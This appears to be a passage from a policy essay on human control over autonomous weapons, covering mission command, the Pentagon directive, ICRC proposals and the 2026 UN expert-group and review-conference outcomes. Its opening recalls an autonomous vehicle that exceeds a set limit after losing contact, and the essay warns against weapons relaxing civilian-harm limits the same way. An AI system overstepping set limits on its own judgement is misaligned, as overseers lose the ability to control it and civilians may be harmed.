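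In the rescue story, the vehicle had more freedom once it lost contact, and it exceeded a limit to serve the purpose of the mission. That was sensible with a dying soldier on board, but a missile built on the same principle might relax a limit on civilian harm to destroy the command post when nobody could object. Any limit meant to protect civilians should therefore stay fixed, or become stricter, when the link fails.

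Another objection is that machines make poor subordinates. Hepworth and his co-authors accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. They agree only with qualifications that a machine can share a commander's understanding and follow the commander's intent. They also say that people may not always be able to predict what the machine will do, and want designers to shape its decisions with constraints and preferences instead. Accepting this unpredictability in a weapon conflicts with the ICRC's demand that users be able to predict its effects.

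Davidovic's objection to language-model agents that combine battlefield data or help manage battles may extend to a weapon that interprets its commander's intent, because the weapon would also take over part of the commander's judgement. The issue is already pressing because, as she reports, the Pentagon's innovation unit offered a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that would let people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language. An experienced officer can follow the order "Destroy the post but avoid unnecessary harm", but giving it to a missile leaves the software to decide what counts as unnecessary.

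Responsibility is also less certain under meaningful human command than the proposal suggests. Accountability depends on a whole unit's rules and habits instead of one operator's ability to intervene. This may be fairer to operators, but the tracing condition still requires that at least one person understood the weapon.

On balance, decisions before launch are a necessary part of control but a poor substitute for control after launch. They work for changes the commander foresaw. If a vaccination clinic opens in the target building 30 minutes after launch and no instruction covers it, an officer with a data link still has a chance to respond.

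### American policy and the ICRC's proposals

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The 2023 edition was probably still current in November 2026, the date of a draft by Lundgren and Wood that uses it. The directive relies mainly on testing, on limits that the commander sets, and on senior officials, who must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. It doesn't require a data link or a person's approval for each strike.

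The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon's directive cover both a ship's defensive gun and a drone that searches for hours, but it also makes a breach hard to prove. The directive applies only to American forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it on its own.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all others, it proposes limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of an attack, and would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also require effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation, or self-neutralization where necessary.

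This combination is stronger than any one control, because limits still protect civilians if the supervisor is inattentive. It would also rule out some attacks that are lawful today, such as an autonomous attack on a tank in a village where the expected harm to civilians is small. But an army could still use a weapon whose operator chooses the target, as with the rebels' pick-up trucks.

### What the expert group adopted

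On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the UN group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a set of non-binding elements for a possible instrument. The chair summarised them for a preparatory meeting a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides the definition described earlier, the elements confirm that the law of war applies and list prohibitions. They also require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and include measures to reduce risks and ensure accountability.

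The draft that states discussed in the final week was more specific about what people must be able to do after activation. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the draft's paragraph on human control included "the ability to deactivate or neutralize the autonomous weapon system". It also called for limits on targets, time, space and the number of engagements, and for assurances that only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission.

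Much of this may not have survived. A December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". States were still negotiating the paragraphs on the human role on the evening before the last day. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum basis for moving forward. By the following week, Switzerland regretted that some elements it considered central were gone.

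Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama said the adopted text lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and France said its omissions included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. Italy, by contrast, said the text did include measures to put control into practice. The chair's summary mentions such measures but not deactivation. The phrase about deactivation is therefore good evidence of what many states wanted, but not of what they all agreed to.

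Even the draft wording did not specify how late in an attack people must be able to deactivate the weapon, or whether a timer would be enough. Italy described control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", which could include limits set before launch. Türkiye said before the adoption that control should not mean constant direct control in every phase. A state that preferred meaningful human command could probably accept both statements.

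None of this would normally apply to the command-post missile, which falls outside the group's definition.

### The November 2026 conference

The parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the elements. They gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028, Anews reports. The group will develop an instrument and, in 2028, recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to one was "still open", according to another Anews report.

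Support for a treaty was wide but not universal. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text and more than 95 in favour of a treaty at the conference itself. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

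In September, Russia said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use artificial intelligence and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also said such weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

The first claim is correct, but it leaves open what an attacker must do after launch. The ICRC, Sari and Jensen all start from Article 57 and disagree on this. If each state chooses its own form of control, one state could decide that an operator watching ten videos is enough.

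The United States praised the elements on control and human judgement but said the experts needed more time. It wanted a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply the law. Anews says the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

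The United States has reasonably called for more detailed work, since a rule on "timely" intervention means little until somebody decides how many seconds an operator needs. But states could do this work while negotiating a treaty. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law.

Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for negotiations limited to one year. They said armies were already testing and deploying these weapons, and blamed years of stalemate largely on states that misused the consensus rule.

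The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity. It argues in its position paper that some of the most successful bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had widely adopted the weapon. This supports acting soon against weapons that target people, but it applies less to anti-radar drones like the Harpy, which several armies already own.

If the expert group fails again, supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. South Africa, which wants a treaty, has warned against moving the talks because rival forums could deepen divisions. States have gone ahead without the major powers before. In the 1990s, those that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left the convention's process and concluded their own treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage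 sales and set a standard for other armies, but it would not bind states that refused to sign it.
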